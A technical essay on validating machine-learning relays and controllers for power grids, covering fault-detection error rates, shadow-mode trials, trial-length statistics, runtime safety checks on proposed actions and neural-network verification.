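Relays need a different kind of test because a relay makes one important decision, whether to trip, and can get it wrong in two ways. *Dependability* is how reliably a relay trips when it should, and *security* is how reliably it avoids tripping when it should not. A relay that misses a fault leaves a damaged line energised, and one that trips needlessly cuts off a healthy line. PSRC, the IEEE relaying committee, notes that improving one usually worsens the other. Faster relays tend to trip falsely more often, and more secure relays tend to be slower or less sensitive.

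The standard way to check a relay is to replay recorded faults. Many relays and fault recorders save the voltages and currents around each event. A test set with amplifiers plays these recordings into the relay's terminals, and the tester notes whether the relay tripped and after how many milliseconds. The recordings have to include events that should not cause a trip, such as faults on neighbouring lines, capacitor switching and the inrush current when a transformer is switched on.

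Replay is an open-loop test because opening the breaker does not change the recording. This matters little when the relay only has to determine whether to trip. A function that determines when to reconnect a line, like the arc detector described earlier, also needs testing on a real-time simulator, where reconnecting too early brings the fault back.

Relays are hard to validate in service because faults are rare. PSRC reports that the State Grid Corporation of China's lines above 220 kilovolts have about one fault a year for every 310 kilometres, so a 100-kilometre line would have one about every three years. Showing with 95% confidence that a relay catches at least 99.9% of faults requires about 3,000 faults without a miss, or about 9,300 years of service on that line.

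Developers can train a protection method on fault records from other lines or on simulated faults. PSRC warns that patterns from one line may not apply to another and that real faults often look different from simulated ones. It recommends evaluating every learned method on field data, regardless of what data it was trained on.

In one of PSRC's examples, researchers trained a classifier on 3,495 simulated disturbances and tested it on recordings from a utility in the south-western United States. Only 84 of the utility's 1,013 usable recordings had an explanation in its logs, so the test used 81 events, of which 58 were faults. The classifier recognised all 58 faults, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

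In another PSRC example, two algorithms classified faults from high-frequency waves on a simulated distribution line with 99.84% and 100% accuracy. But every case was a fault, and the algorithms only had to identify its type, so the test provides no evidence about security.

### Faults that draw almost no current

Machine learning has the most to offer for faults that conventional relays are worst at detecting. A broken wire that falls on dry sand or asphalt may draw almost no current, and *Ground alert* (Stoupis, Maharsi and colleagues, 2004) reports that even on reinforced concrete it draws only about 75 amperes. Relays triggered by large currents cannot detect these *high-impedance faults*, although the wire can still kill someone or start a fire.

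PSRC's example of a neural network for detecting high-impedance faults comes from a 1991 project at New York State Electric & Gas. The developers trained it on more than 300 data sets made from field recordings and combinations of them. In the published case, which involved a wire dropped on ice, the network clearly separated the faulted line from a healthy one once the inputs included the rate of change of the current. PSRC considers the project a successful demonstration. But neither PSRC's account nor the developers' patent, *Method and apparatus for detecting high-impedance faults in electrical power systems*, gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so a buyer could not judge the detector from them.

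*A Novel Approach for Ground Fault Detection* (2008) reports detection and false alarm rates. Its best single network took three cycles of current as input, or a twentieth of a second on a 60-hertz grid. It made 12 mistakes on the 600 training cases. On 3,600 new cases, it detected 86% of faults and raised false alarms in 17% of the harmless cases. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 11.8% but also reduced detection to 77.7%. Requiring agreement with a second network also reduced false alarms, without improving detection much.

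ABB, the manufacturer that published *Ground alert*, left the neural network out of the first version of its relay. That version used two other methods, which detected close to 100% of the faults in a set of Canadian field recordings with about 8% false alarms. The design allowed the network to be added later as a third vote.

Recent field tests cast doubt on much of the data behind such detectors. Fitzgerald, Tuccillo and colleagues (2025), in *New Revealing of High-Impedance Fault Testing on Normally Loaded Distribution Feeders*, staged 22 faults on two live feeders of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, while customers were using power. They laid wires on soil and gravel and connected tree branches between a live wire and the ground. They found several things that laboratory tests tend to miss:

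- A wire on the ground may lie still. In one test the current rose to 7.5 amperes at once and stayed there, whereas some detectors look for the erratic arcs of a bouncing wire.
- Most of the freshly cut branches took 10 to 17 minutes to develop into a fault large enough to trip the test equipment. In the early stage they carried less than an ampere, often with no visible arc.
- Protection sensors in substations are imprecise at such low currents, so the fine detail that many detectors rely on may be wrong.

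A neural network trained on arcing faults and given 50 milliseconds of data at a time would probably detect nothing unusual for most of those minutes, when a trip could still prevent a fire.

The tests were also partly artificial because the team put resistors in series with many of the faults for safety. The current through a eucalyptus branch with 800 ohms in the circuit reached 5 amperes after 12 minutes. A similar branch tested without the resistors carried 40 amperes in under four minutes, and the test ended in a violent explosion. Anyone training a detector on staged faults needs to know which resistors the testers used.

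### Five real faults among 10,000 harmless events

Detection rates also mislead when real faults are rare. Suppose that a group of feeders has 5 high-impedance faults a year and 10,000 harmless switching events that look a little like them. A detector catches 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm on only 1% of the harmless events. It will trip correctly 4.75 times a year and wrongly 100 times. The share of trips that are real is

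d × F / (d × F + a × H),

where d is the detection rate, F the number of faults, a the false-alarm rate and H the number of harmless events. Here it is 4.75 / 104.75, or about 4.5%. A crew sent out after each trip would find nothing wrong more than 19 times out of 20.

The published false-alarm rates are much higher than 1%. The table applies them to the same made-up feeders.

| Detector | Faults detected | False alarms | False trips a year | Share of trips that are real |
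|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 95% | 1% | 100 | 4.5% |
| ABB relay, Stoupis and colleagues | close to 100% | about 8% | 800 | 0.6% |
| Neural network, threshold 0.5 | 86.06% | 17.06% | 1,706 | 0.25% |
| Neural network, threshold 0.75 | 83.7% | 14.8% | 1,480 | 0.28% |
| Neural network, threshold 0.95 | 77.7% | 11.8% | 1,180 | 0.33% |

The real figures could be better, because developers often fill test sets with difficult cases and most switching on a feeder may be easy to recognise. They could also be worse, because a network that judged every three-cycle window separately would make 1.7 million decisions a day. Designers therefore have to require many positive results in a row.

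The made-up detector would need a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 2,100 for even half of its trips to be real. Showing that takes about 6,300 harmless events without a false trip, or more than seven months of recordings from these feeders. Harmless events are easy to record, so a buyer can reasonably demand this test even where real faults are scarce.

A utility can also limit the harm from false alarms. Pepco, which serves the Washington area, installed several hundred relays with high-impedance detection in the early 2000s and at first let them only raise alarms. It allowed them to trip after confirming that the alarms matched reports of fallen wires, according to *Recent Utility Experience with High Impedance Fault Detection* (2020). Stoupis and colleagues suggest tripping for faults on a main feeder and only raising an alarm for those on side branches, since a trip may also cut power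 to traffic lights and life-support equipment.

### Why few relays use learned functions

Conventional protection already works very well for ordinary short circuits, so a learned function could improve it only slightly but make it much worse. PSRC adds that conventional methods "fail 'predictably'", so engineers can find the cause and correct it, while learned methods tend to do badly on patterns missing from their training. Manufacturers run thousands of test cases on a conventional relay, and PSRC expects learned ones to need many more, which makes testing more expensive.

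PSRC asks anyone proposing a learned relay why a model that uses the same measurements and features as existing relays should separate faults from other events any better. If the model instead uses abstract features with no clear link to the physics, PSRC asks why those features should be expected to hold in new conditions.

On the first question, proponents reasonably argue that existing relays are already classifiers, with thresholds that engineers set from studies and experience, and that algorithms can draw those boundaries from far more data than a person can take in. They also point to problems that have no clean physical model, such as fallen wires and secondary arcs. Inverter-based plants also make it harder to find good relay settings with conventional calculations. On the second question, researchers are working on models that build in physical laws, and PSRC expects these to combine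 the strengths of both approaches.

Voting is the most practical reply. If two detectors each have a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false trips on the hypothetical feeders from 100 a year to one. Detection falls from 95% to 90%, and about 82% of trips are real. But two detectors that measure the same current will not be fully independent, because an unusual switching event can cause false alarms in both.

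There is therefore a good case for using learned functions where no conventional method works well and a wrong answer does little harm. The arc detector meets both conditions, because its output is one of several votes and a mistake usually results in a failed reconnection. The case for letting a learned function trip a line by itself is much weaker, because the published error rates for high-impedance faults are all far too high to support it.

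PSRC's acceptance criteria seem too loose to establish an error rate. The committee asks for tests of at least two critical scenarios with real data, a period in monitoring mode, a start at non-critical sites and a backup in case of failure. The last three requirements are sensible, but two scenarios provide almost no evidence about that rate.

### What a rig cannot test

A rig runs no faster than the real grid. Running the voltage controller through one five-minute cycle in each of the 16,000 scenarios required by its failure budget would take 56 continuous days. Owners therefore need software simulation for most cases and should save the rig for the worst cases and those that depend on timing.

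The simulated grid on the rig also inherits any errors in the grid model it came from, such as wrong inverter settings.

Most test rigs hold only one or a few devices, but a utility may install the same learned function in several hundred relays, and a storm or a distant fault can disturb all of them in the same second. If the function mishandles that disturbance, the relays will all make the same mistake, whereas engineers normally count on a second relay to make up for a failure in the first. Testers can load many simulated copies into the real-time simulator, but those copies leave out the relay hardware.

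The rig also cannot reproduce conditions at the site. Installers connect sensors the wrong way round, enter a wrong transformer ratio or load an old version of the firmware. Trees, soil and customers' equipment differ from one feeder to the next, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found that even the species of branch changed how the fault developed. An owner can find such problems only by running the installed device on measurements from its own feeder.

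## Running in shadow mode beside the operators

In shadow mode, a learned component runs on live data from the grid where it will be used, but nobody acts on its output. This is nearly a complete test for a forecaster, because its predictions can be compared with the real outcome a few hours later. It also works well for a fault detector, because faults occur whether or not the detector catches them. A controller is harder to test this way because nobody carries out its proposed actions, so their effects on the grid can't be observed.

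### Setting up the trial

A shadow trial of a learned controller needs five things:

1. **A live data feed.** The controller should read the same measurements, with the same delays, as it will in service. A cleaned copy from an archive would hide the missing and late readings that the trial ought to find.
2. **A frozen version.** The owner fixes the trained network, its settings and the software around it. If any of them changes, the count of evidence starts again.
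3. **No write access.** The controller's account can read from the control system but cannot send commands to it.
4. **A log.** For every cycle, software stores the inputs, the model version, the recommendation, the time it took, what the operators did, and the calculated effect of both choices.
5. **A review of disagreements.** Engineers and operators go through the cases where the two choices differed and decide which was better, ideally without knowing which one came from the controller.

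*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes a recent shadow-mode trial in a hotel rather than on a grid. Since September 2026, a frozen controller for cooling valves has run on 104 units, making a new decision every five minutes. Two independent gates block it from sending commands, and the team checked that no command in the building's records came from it.

The trial soon revealed problems that the team's simulations had missed, without affecting the hotel's guests. In one type of unit, the fan was off in 23% of cycles, although the training data had shown those fans always running. The controller's output for those units jumped between extremes. The team also could not yet calculate any savings because an energy meter was faulty.

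Reviewers should compare the effects of the operator's and the controller's choices more than the choices themselves. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, calculated all the best available switching schedules for one congested day on part of the Dutch grid. The roughly 164 million schedules had only 83 different combinations of line loading, switching effort and complexity. An operator and a controller could easily pick different but equally good schedules, which a simple agreement rate would count as a disagreement.

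### The outcome that nobody observes

Suppose that at 5 p.m. on a winter evening the example voltage controller recommends switching off a capacitor bank. The operators leave it on, and the voltage at the weakest substation stays at 97%. To judge the recommendation, an engineer loads the saved state of the grid into a power flow calculation and switches the bank off there. The calculated voltage is 95%, or 90% after the loss of the worst line, which is at the limit. If the real grid is slightly weaker than the model, the voltage after that loss would be 89%, and the recommendation was dangerous. The engineer cannot check this against the log, because the operators never switched the bank off.

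At 5.05 p.m. the bank is still on, so the controller repeats its recommendation, and by 6 p.m. one disagreement takes up twelve rows of the log. In service, the controller would have acted once and then responded to a changed grid. In shadow mode, as in a test on recorded data, the controller is never tested under the conditions that its own errors would create.

| Pass criterion for the voltage controller | What a shadow trial provides |
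|---|---|
| An answer within 30 seconds in 99.9% of cycles | A direct measurement |
| Conditions inside the operating envelope for 95% of the year | A direct measurement, after a full year |
| At most one dangerous decision in 5,300 | A calculation for each decision, starting from the grid as the operators left it |
| Energy losses at least 2% below the baseline | A calculation, one step at a time |
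| Voltage out of range in at most 0.2% of intervals | No direct evidence, because the recorded voltages follow from the operators' actions |
| At most 14 capacitor switchings a day | No direct evidence, because recommendations repeat until someone acts on them |

Owners can reduce the problem in two ways. Whenever operators switch something, engineers can run the same power flow on that action and compare the result with the voltages measured five minutes later. This shows how far to trust the calculations, but only for the kinds of action that operators take. Engineers can also start a simulation from the live state every hour and let the controller run it for the next few hours, using the demand that actually occurred. The controller then has to respond to the effects of its own earlier actions, though the simulated grid moves further from the measured one the longer it runs.

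Ali and colleagues proposed five levels of evidence for building control that separate these claims:

- A comparison in a simulator supports a claim about the simulator.
- Scores on held-out past data show how the controller's choices relate to that data.
- A shadow trial supports a claim about the advice.
- Only an active pilot shows what the controller does to the building.
- A final stage certifies the savings against an independent baseline.

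One study concluded from a 60-day replay that such tests can show a controller is fit to take control, but not that it performs better than the existing system. The same applies to a grid controller, though the standard for fitness is much higher because a mistake can black out a city.

### When operators start to use the advice

In advisory mode, the operators see the controller's recommendations and carry out the ones they agree with. Engineers can then compare the calculated effects of those actions with the measured effects.

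However, the recommendations that operators carry out are a selective sample. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them bad. The operators reject 15 of the bad ones and 185 of the good ones. Of the 800 they carry out, five are bad, or 0.6%, although the controller's real error rate is 2%. The 0.6% is a fair estimate of how the controller and the operators perform together, but an owner who used it to justify letting the controller act alone would underestimate its errors by a factor of three.

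Seeing the controller's advice also changes operators' decisions, so those decisions are no longer an independent baseline. If agreement with a frozen controller rises from 80% to 95% over a few months, the operators may have learned from it, or they may have stopped checking its advice. One remedy is to have operators enter their own plan before they see the recommendation, at least for a sample of cases. Another is to switch the advice off on randomly chosen days and compare the results. Ali and colleagues plan a similar comparison in their active pilot, with the two control systems running on alternate days.

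### The voltage controller in Jiangsu

Diao, Shi and colleagues trained a voltage controller by reinforcement learning and installed it in November 2019 in the control centre of the Jiangsu Electric Power Company, in eastern China (*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, 2020). Every five minutes, the controller read a snapshot of the grid from the *energy management system*, the software that control rooms use to monitor and operate a grid. It then chose voltage targets for five power plants around the city of Zhangjiagang, whose high-voltage grid has 45 substations and about 100 lines.

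The team collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. In 1,019 of them, at least one voltage was outside 97% to 107% of normal. The controller's settings corrected all the voltages in 1,014 of these cases and improved them in the other five. They also reduced energy losses by an average of 3.6%. The controller produced valid settings for 99.41% of all the snapshots.

Only the snapshots and the controller's speed (under 20 milliseconds) were live measurements. The corrected voltages and the lower losses came from a power flow program. The paper mentions a separate closed-loop pilot, which would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone, but gives no results from it.

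The 99.41% is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons:

- It leaves about 43 snapshots without valid settings, or 1 in 170. An invalid answer isn't necessarily dangerous, but the test did not check N-1 security, so nobody knows how many of the valid ones were.
- Six weeks contain 12,096 five-minute intervals, so the team had snapshots for only 60% of them. The paper doesn't explain the gaps. If snapshots tend to fail when the grid is under stress, the hardest hours are missing.
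- The team used most of the same snapshots for training. They also appear to have shuffled several copies of the data together before splitting off a test set, which would put identical snapshots on both sides.
- They updated the controller twice a week. The result therefore covers about a dozen versions, with roughly 600 snapshots each.

The paper also doesn't compare the controller with what the operators did next. The voltage was out of range in 14% of snapshots, which is a lot for a working grid. The operators may have accepted a wider range than the test used, or the voltages may have recovered by themselves within a few minutes.

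A follow-up by some of the same researchers tested the method harder. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, used 10,433 Jiangsu snapshots from January to March 2020, all of them with voltages or line flows outside their limits. Training was fragile. With no reward for solving a case, the controller never learned a good policy, and it learned fastest when that reward was very large. They then compared four ways of choosing settings on 1,000 test cases, again in simulation:

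| Method | Cases left unsolved | Average attempts per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, tried over and over | 13 | 12.0 |
| Learned controller, with some randomness in its choices | 16 | 2.9 |
| Learned controller, always using its preferred choice | 22 | 1 |
| Network trained to copy successful random settings | 21 | 1 |

Random settings solved more cases than the learned controller because they got up to 1,000 attempts at each one, which no operator would allow on a real grid. Still, the comparison shows that at least nine of the controller's 22 failures had a solution. The copying method worked about as well and was much simpler to train, so there is little reason to prefer reinforcement learning for this task. An owner would want to know that before paying for a long trial of the reinforcement learning controller.

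A later paper, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), describes the same type of controller in a provincial control centre in East China. A conventional automatic voltage control system was already running there around the clock, so the learned controller started from the voltages that system had left. In about 3,000 test snapshots, the learned controller corrected every voltage within two attempts, according to power flow calculations. This supports adding it to the conventional system but does not show that it could replace that system. The paper recommends retraining every day, so each version would make only 288 decisions before it was out of date, far too few to learn much about it from a shadow trial.

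### Switching advice in the Netherlands and Britain

TenneT, the system operator for the Netherlands, has gone further and put a tool into advisory use. The tool, GridOptions, recommends how to arrange the switches in substations to relieve overloaded lines. It searches through possible arrangements instead of learning from data, but testing it on a live grid poses the same problems as testing a learned controller.

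Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how it works. The first version covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. On the evening before each day, it takes the forecasts of generation and demand and works through these steps:

1. It calculates line loadings for every allowed arrangement in every time step, using a fast, simplified power flow.
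2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest periods.
3. It joins them into schedules for the day that balance line loading against the amount of switching.
4. It picks 20 to 30 schedules that differ from one another, checks them with the full power flow program that operators normally use, and shows them on a dashboard.

A simple schedule could often cut the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, though these figures are calculated from forecasts. The paper lists checking the schedules afterwards against real-time snapshots as a possible extension, but an owner should do that check first. When operators carry out a recommended schedule, the next day's measurements show whether the loading fell as predicted.

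TenneT gave up part of the tool's flexibility in its first deployment. Searching for new schedules every day took too long, and operators had to study each unfamiliar schedule before they could trust it. TenneT therefore gave them a shortlist that changes perhaps once a month. This also makes the advice much easier to validate, because evidence accumulates about the same few schedules.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators make every decision and carry out every action. All eight completed every task, though some needed help, and the three who rated the workload found it minimal. Their trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69 out of 100. But the test never included a poor recommendation, so it can't be used to estimate how often operators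 would catch one, and the failure budget for the voltage controller depends on that rate. Operators also skipped the drawing that shows the exact switching actions because they already knew them. Skipping it is reasonable when the shortlist is fixed but risky if the schedules change daily.

A disagreement review can't find a good option that both the tool and the operators overlooked. Groeneveld and colleagues showed how a search can miss such options. On the congested day they studied, a single failure would have overloaded lines in most hours under the usual grid arrangement, with a peak of 144% of the limit. Their exact search found schedules that removed these overloads with one change of arrangement during the day. A well-tuned evolutionary search, which improves a population of schedules by combining and altering them, found none. They did not compare their method with GridOptions,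 and they used a simplified power flow, perfect forecasts and one day of data. But their search took under three minutes once the line loadings were ready, so an owner could run it each night and compare its schedules with the choices of the tool and the operators.

Few other operators have got this far. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025) reviewed such tools worldwide, drawing on interviews with six vendors and nine system operators between June and October 2025. It found partly developed tools in use at 13 system operators, but "confined to test environments or limited control room support". Usually a support team ran the studies and passed the results to the operators by hand. None of the tools could handle line loading, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. Even limited support can save money, as one tool in North America had saved $100 million in congestion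 costs.

NESO also found that vendors often build their own model of the network, separate from the one in the energy management system. This can ruin a shadow trial, because if the two models differ on which lines are in service, the log will fill with disagreements unrelated to the quality of the advice. An owner should compare the two models on the same snapshot before counting disagreements. NESO plans to have a first tool for line loading in the control room by March 2028 and a complete one by April 2036.

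### How long a trial must last

Suppose the voltage controller runs in shadow mode for a year and reviewers find no dangerous decision among its 105,120. If each decision has a chance p of being dangerous, the probability of such a clean year is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁵'¹²⁰.

If each of a controller's 105,120 decisions in a year independently has probability p of being dangerous, the chance of a year without a dangerous decision falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 105,120. A year without one therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the controller makes no more than about three dangerous decisions a year on average. In general, T years without a failure show a rate below 3/T a year, so showing a rate below one failure in ten years would take 30 years without a failure.

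| Tolerated failures | Trial length with no failures | Trial length with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year | 55 days | 87 days |
| 12 a year | 3 months | 4.7 months |
| 1 a year | 3 years | 4.7 years |
| 1 in ten years | 30 years | 47 years |

The top row is for the example voltage controller's limit of one dangerous decision in 5,300. That limit is much easier to show because it assumes that the action check stops 99 out of 100 dangerous decisions and that people correct half of the rest in time. Eight weeks of shadow running provide no evidence of how often people would do so. If the owner doesn't count on them, the limit halves to 10 dangerous decisions a year, and showing that takes about 110 days without a failure. The owner needs the full 30 years only if they don't count on the action check either.

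The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at any time of year, that reviewers recognise every dangerous decision, and that neither the model nor the grid changes. The independence assumption matters less than one might expect for a yearly limit, because reviewers can count a run of bad decisions on one afternoon as a single failure.

The assumption about timing is the most harmful. Suppose a severe winter storm hits the region once every five years on average, and the controller fails in every such storm, in a way that also defeats the action check and the operators. It would then fail twice as often as the owner will tolerate. A one-year trial has an 82% chance of containing no storm, in which case the controller passes. Even a ten-year trial would miss the problem about 14% of the time. Nearly all of the 105,120 decisions in a quiet year are made in conditions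 that a simple rule could also handle, so adding more of them hardly helps.

Showing a benefit is much quicker than showing safety. Ali and colleagues estimate that an active pilot in a building could establish a 10% energy saving in about four weeks and a 5% saving in about four months, with fairly loose confidence limits. Savings accumulate daily, while a rare failure may occur once or not at all during a pilot. A successful pilot can therefore easily give an owner more confidence in a controller's safety than the data support.

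### Getting evidence faster

Replaying past crises tests the controller in the conditions where failures probably occur. If it handles five recorded storms without failing, its chance of failing in the next one is below 45% with 95% confidence. With one storm every five years, that means fewer than 0.09 failures a year, just within the limit of one failure in ten years. But five such storms take about 25 years to collect, and the grid of 25 years ago had far less solar and wind power. A storm that developers used in training doesn't count as a test. Engineers would also have to rebuild each storm on today's grid, so this evidence would still come from simulation.

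The controller can run in closed loop through thousands of simulated storms in a week, but all of them use the same grid model. If there is a 10% chance that this model is wrong in a way that matters during storms, a million clean runs do not reduce that chance. The shadow trial can help, because its log allows engineers to compare the grid model's predictions with measurements on the most stressed days that do occur.

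Limiting the controller's authority reduces the number of decisions that could be dangerous. In the voltage example, allowing only one kind of move per cycle keeps the grid N-1 secure after a single wrong action. The owner might then tolerate one wrong action a month, and a three-month trial with no wrong actions can show that the controller meets that limit. Limiting authority seems the best first step because it doesn't depend on having observed a storm, though the power flow study behind it has to cover the most stressed conditions in the envelope. Repeated actions also need a limit, since a frozen sensor can cause the same small mistake every five minutes.

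## Checking each action before it is carried out

The failure budget for the example voltage controller assumed that an automatic check stops 99 out of 100 dangerous decisions. In such a design, the learned controller proposes an action, and a separate, conventional program, which engineers can test line by line, decides whether it reaches the grid. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, traces the idea to Sha's *Simplex architecture* of 2001, in which a capable but unproven controller runs until the system nears the edge of its safe range and a simpler, verified controller takes over. Engineers have since applied the pattern to aircraft and spacecraft.

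The attraction is that the safety argument can rest on the check, so an owner could retrain the controller without repeating the argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this holds. The controller must have no other route to the equipment, every action that the check would permit must be safe, and the fallback must still work afterwards. The probability of breaking a limit over T decisions is then at most

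α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where αₜ is the chance that the permitted actions at step t include a bad one, and η is the chance that the fallback or the reasoning behind it fails. The controller doesn't appear in the formula. But the errors add up. At 105,120 decisions a year, an owner who relies on the check alone and tolerates one failure in ten years needs each α to be below one in a million.

### What the check can test

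The simplest test compares the proposed action with fixed limits on size and rate of change, such as switching at most one capacitor bank per cycle. It needs no grid model and takes almost no time, but it can't separate good actions from bad ones of the same size. The limits also have to be tight enough to exclude changes the equipment can't make. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) limited a learned frequency controller to changes of 300 megawatts per generator every tenth of a second. That limit would let a generator's output change by 1,000 megawatts in under half a second, which no real machine can do.

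Owners can also limit in advance which actions a controller can choose. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) restricts its controllers to substation arrangements that are "structurally" N-1 secure. Designers can check this property before deployment because it depends on how the equipment is connected, but line loadings still need to be checked during operation.

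A live check computes the power flow of the grid as it would be after the action, then repeats the calculation for each contingency. Of the tests covered here, only this one shows whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any single component (the N-1 criterion), and many published checks don't go that far. Shamseldein's check takes about 2 milliseconds to estimate the new line flows with a linear formula and compare voltages with their limits. It then simulates one second of frequency, treating all the generators as a single machine, and rejects the action if frequency would fall to 59.4 hertz, where automatic disconnection of customers starts. Because it models only one machine, the check misses oscillations between regions, as Shamseldein acknowledges.

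### What happens to a bad proposal

The check can correct or reject a bad command. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term *safety filter* for a program that changes the command as little as possible, and *shield* for one that rejects or replaces it.

Correction replaces an unsafe action with the nearest allowed one, which keeps the useful part of the proposal. If the controller asks for a generator voltage of 106% and the limit is 105%, the filter sends 105%. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) builds such repair steps into the learned model itself, so that the dispatch it produces is always feasible. Correction works well for quantities that operators set directly. It works much less well for switching, because two substation arrangements that differ by one switch can send power along different routes, so the nearest allowed arrangement may have very different effects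 from the one proposed. Frequent corrections can also hide a controller that is getting worse, so the log should keep both the original and the corrected action.

Rejecting a command is easier to reason about. *TwinGridShield* (2026), a check designed for language-model agents, takes no action when it rejects a command, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller. But taking no action can be a bad choice on a stressed grid.

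In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a safety shield on a simulated 14-bus grid after a forced line outage. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with no action if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading | Rejections per run |
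|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, but line loading still reached 114% because rejecting a proposal did not remove the overload caused by the outage. The best result came from a controller whose actions the shield rarely rejected. On a 118-bus grid, the plain learned controller survived all 200 steps without a shield, so that test shows no gain in survival. The numbers are provisional because the paper still has placeholders in place of its figures.

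### When the fallback must take over

A fallback has to start before the system reaches a limit. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on controlling mobile phone networks, separates *safe* states, which are within limits, from *recoverable* ones, from which the fallback can return the system to normal without breaking a limit on the way. In the voltage example, rising demand lowers the weakest voltage by half a percentage point every five minutes. If operators need ten minutes to act, a voltage of 95.5% is safe but not recoverable, because it will fall to 94.5%, below the 95% limit, before they have switched anything. The fallback therefore has to start at 96% or higher.

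The same paper requires the fallback to have more authority than the controller it replaces, so that it can undo what the controller did. The voltage controller may move the voltage by about 3 points in a cycle, so its fallback should be allowed to reset all the generators and several capacitor banks at once. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, so the fallback doesn't have to be as good at saving energy.

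Rejection also invites the controller to try again. If each bad proposal has a 5% chance of slipping through, and the errors are independent, the chance that one of ten gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 40%,

and with 50 tries it is 92%, as Wan and colleagues calculate. A power flow gives the same answer every time, so its errors are not random in this way. Still, a controller that keeps trying variants is more likely to end up with an action that a flawed grid model wrongly approves. Owners should limit the number of attempts. They can also have the check draw up its list of permitted actions before it sees any proposal, which is the arrangement that Wan and colleagues' guarantee requires.

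### Proving what a network can never do

An owner might hope to prove before service that the controller never proposes a bad action. *Formal verification* of a neural network proves a bound on its output for every input in a region, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. The statement to prove is

F(x) > 0 for all x in B,

where B is a box that gives each input a range and F is the margin to the limit.

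*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how the most widely known tool bounds a network's output. The tool encloses each neuron's bent function between straight lines, which are easy to bound. Take a neuron that outputs max(0, z), with z between −1 and 3. The line from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3 is never below the neuron's output, but at z = 0 it gives 0.75 where the true output is 0. The final bound is still valid, but these gaps build up from layer to layer and make it loose. If the bound does not prove that the limit is met, the tool splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

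The method has grown quickly. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reported a speed-up of more than 100 times over a standard solver. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) tested grids of up to 1,354 buses with a six-hour limit, but it used simplified power flow and bounded only how far a learned dispatch could be from the cheapest one. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) used the full power flow equations for grids of 57 to 793 buses. Its networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons, which is very small by current standards. One type predicts the voltage at every bus from the demand. The table shows how far its predictions could be outside the voltage limits, as a share of normal voltage.

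| Grid | Worst case in 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling | Proven ceiling after training to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 344% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 3% | 132% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 13% | 273% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 1% | 5,300% | 35% |

The true worst case lies between the worst result found in testing and the computed ceiling. A ceiling of 53 times normal voltage mostly reflects loose bounds. Special training cut it to 35%, which is still useless to an operator who allows about 5% either way. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints, but they mean that they computed a ceiling for each one, not that the network obeys them. They did prove that one network never overloads a line on the 57-bus grid and that another keeps its generator voltage settings within limits on the 118-bus grid, though a simple clamp would also guarantee the latter.

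The proofs hold only for demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal level at every bus, for one arrangement of the lines, and for correct grid data. They do not cover a very cold evening or a line outage, and they no longer apply once the neural network is retrained.

Methods that only search for failures can handle larger networks. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studied networks with up to almost 10 million parameters that choose which power lines to switch off to prevent wildfires. In about 30 seconds or less, an optimiser found inputs that led the networks to cut off between 1.15 and 3.6 times as much demand as the worst of 100 random samples. This shows that a network can do at least that much harm, but it doesn't set an upper limit. The method therefore belongs with simulation tests and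 can't replace checking each action before it is carried out.

### Audited Selective Verification

A full N-1 check of every proposed action can be slow, so operators often estimate line loadings after each contingency with a linear formula, rank the contingencies, and run full power flows only on those that look dangerous. They can use past cases to calibrate the score below which they skip a contingency. A learned screening method would work the same way.

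The calibration fails when a new controller moves the grid to operating points that the old operators avoided, because the same score then means a higher risk. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, showed this on three public test grids. No more than 15% of skipped contingencies were supposed to overload a line, but with thresholds calibrated on past data, the share reached 50% to 86% on two of the grids under heavier load. On the largest grid, the shortcut predicted no overload for 97% of the stressed contingencies, although all of them caused one, and changing the threshold cannot correct such a score.

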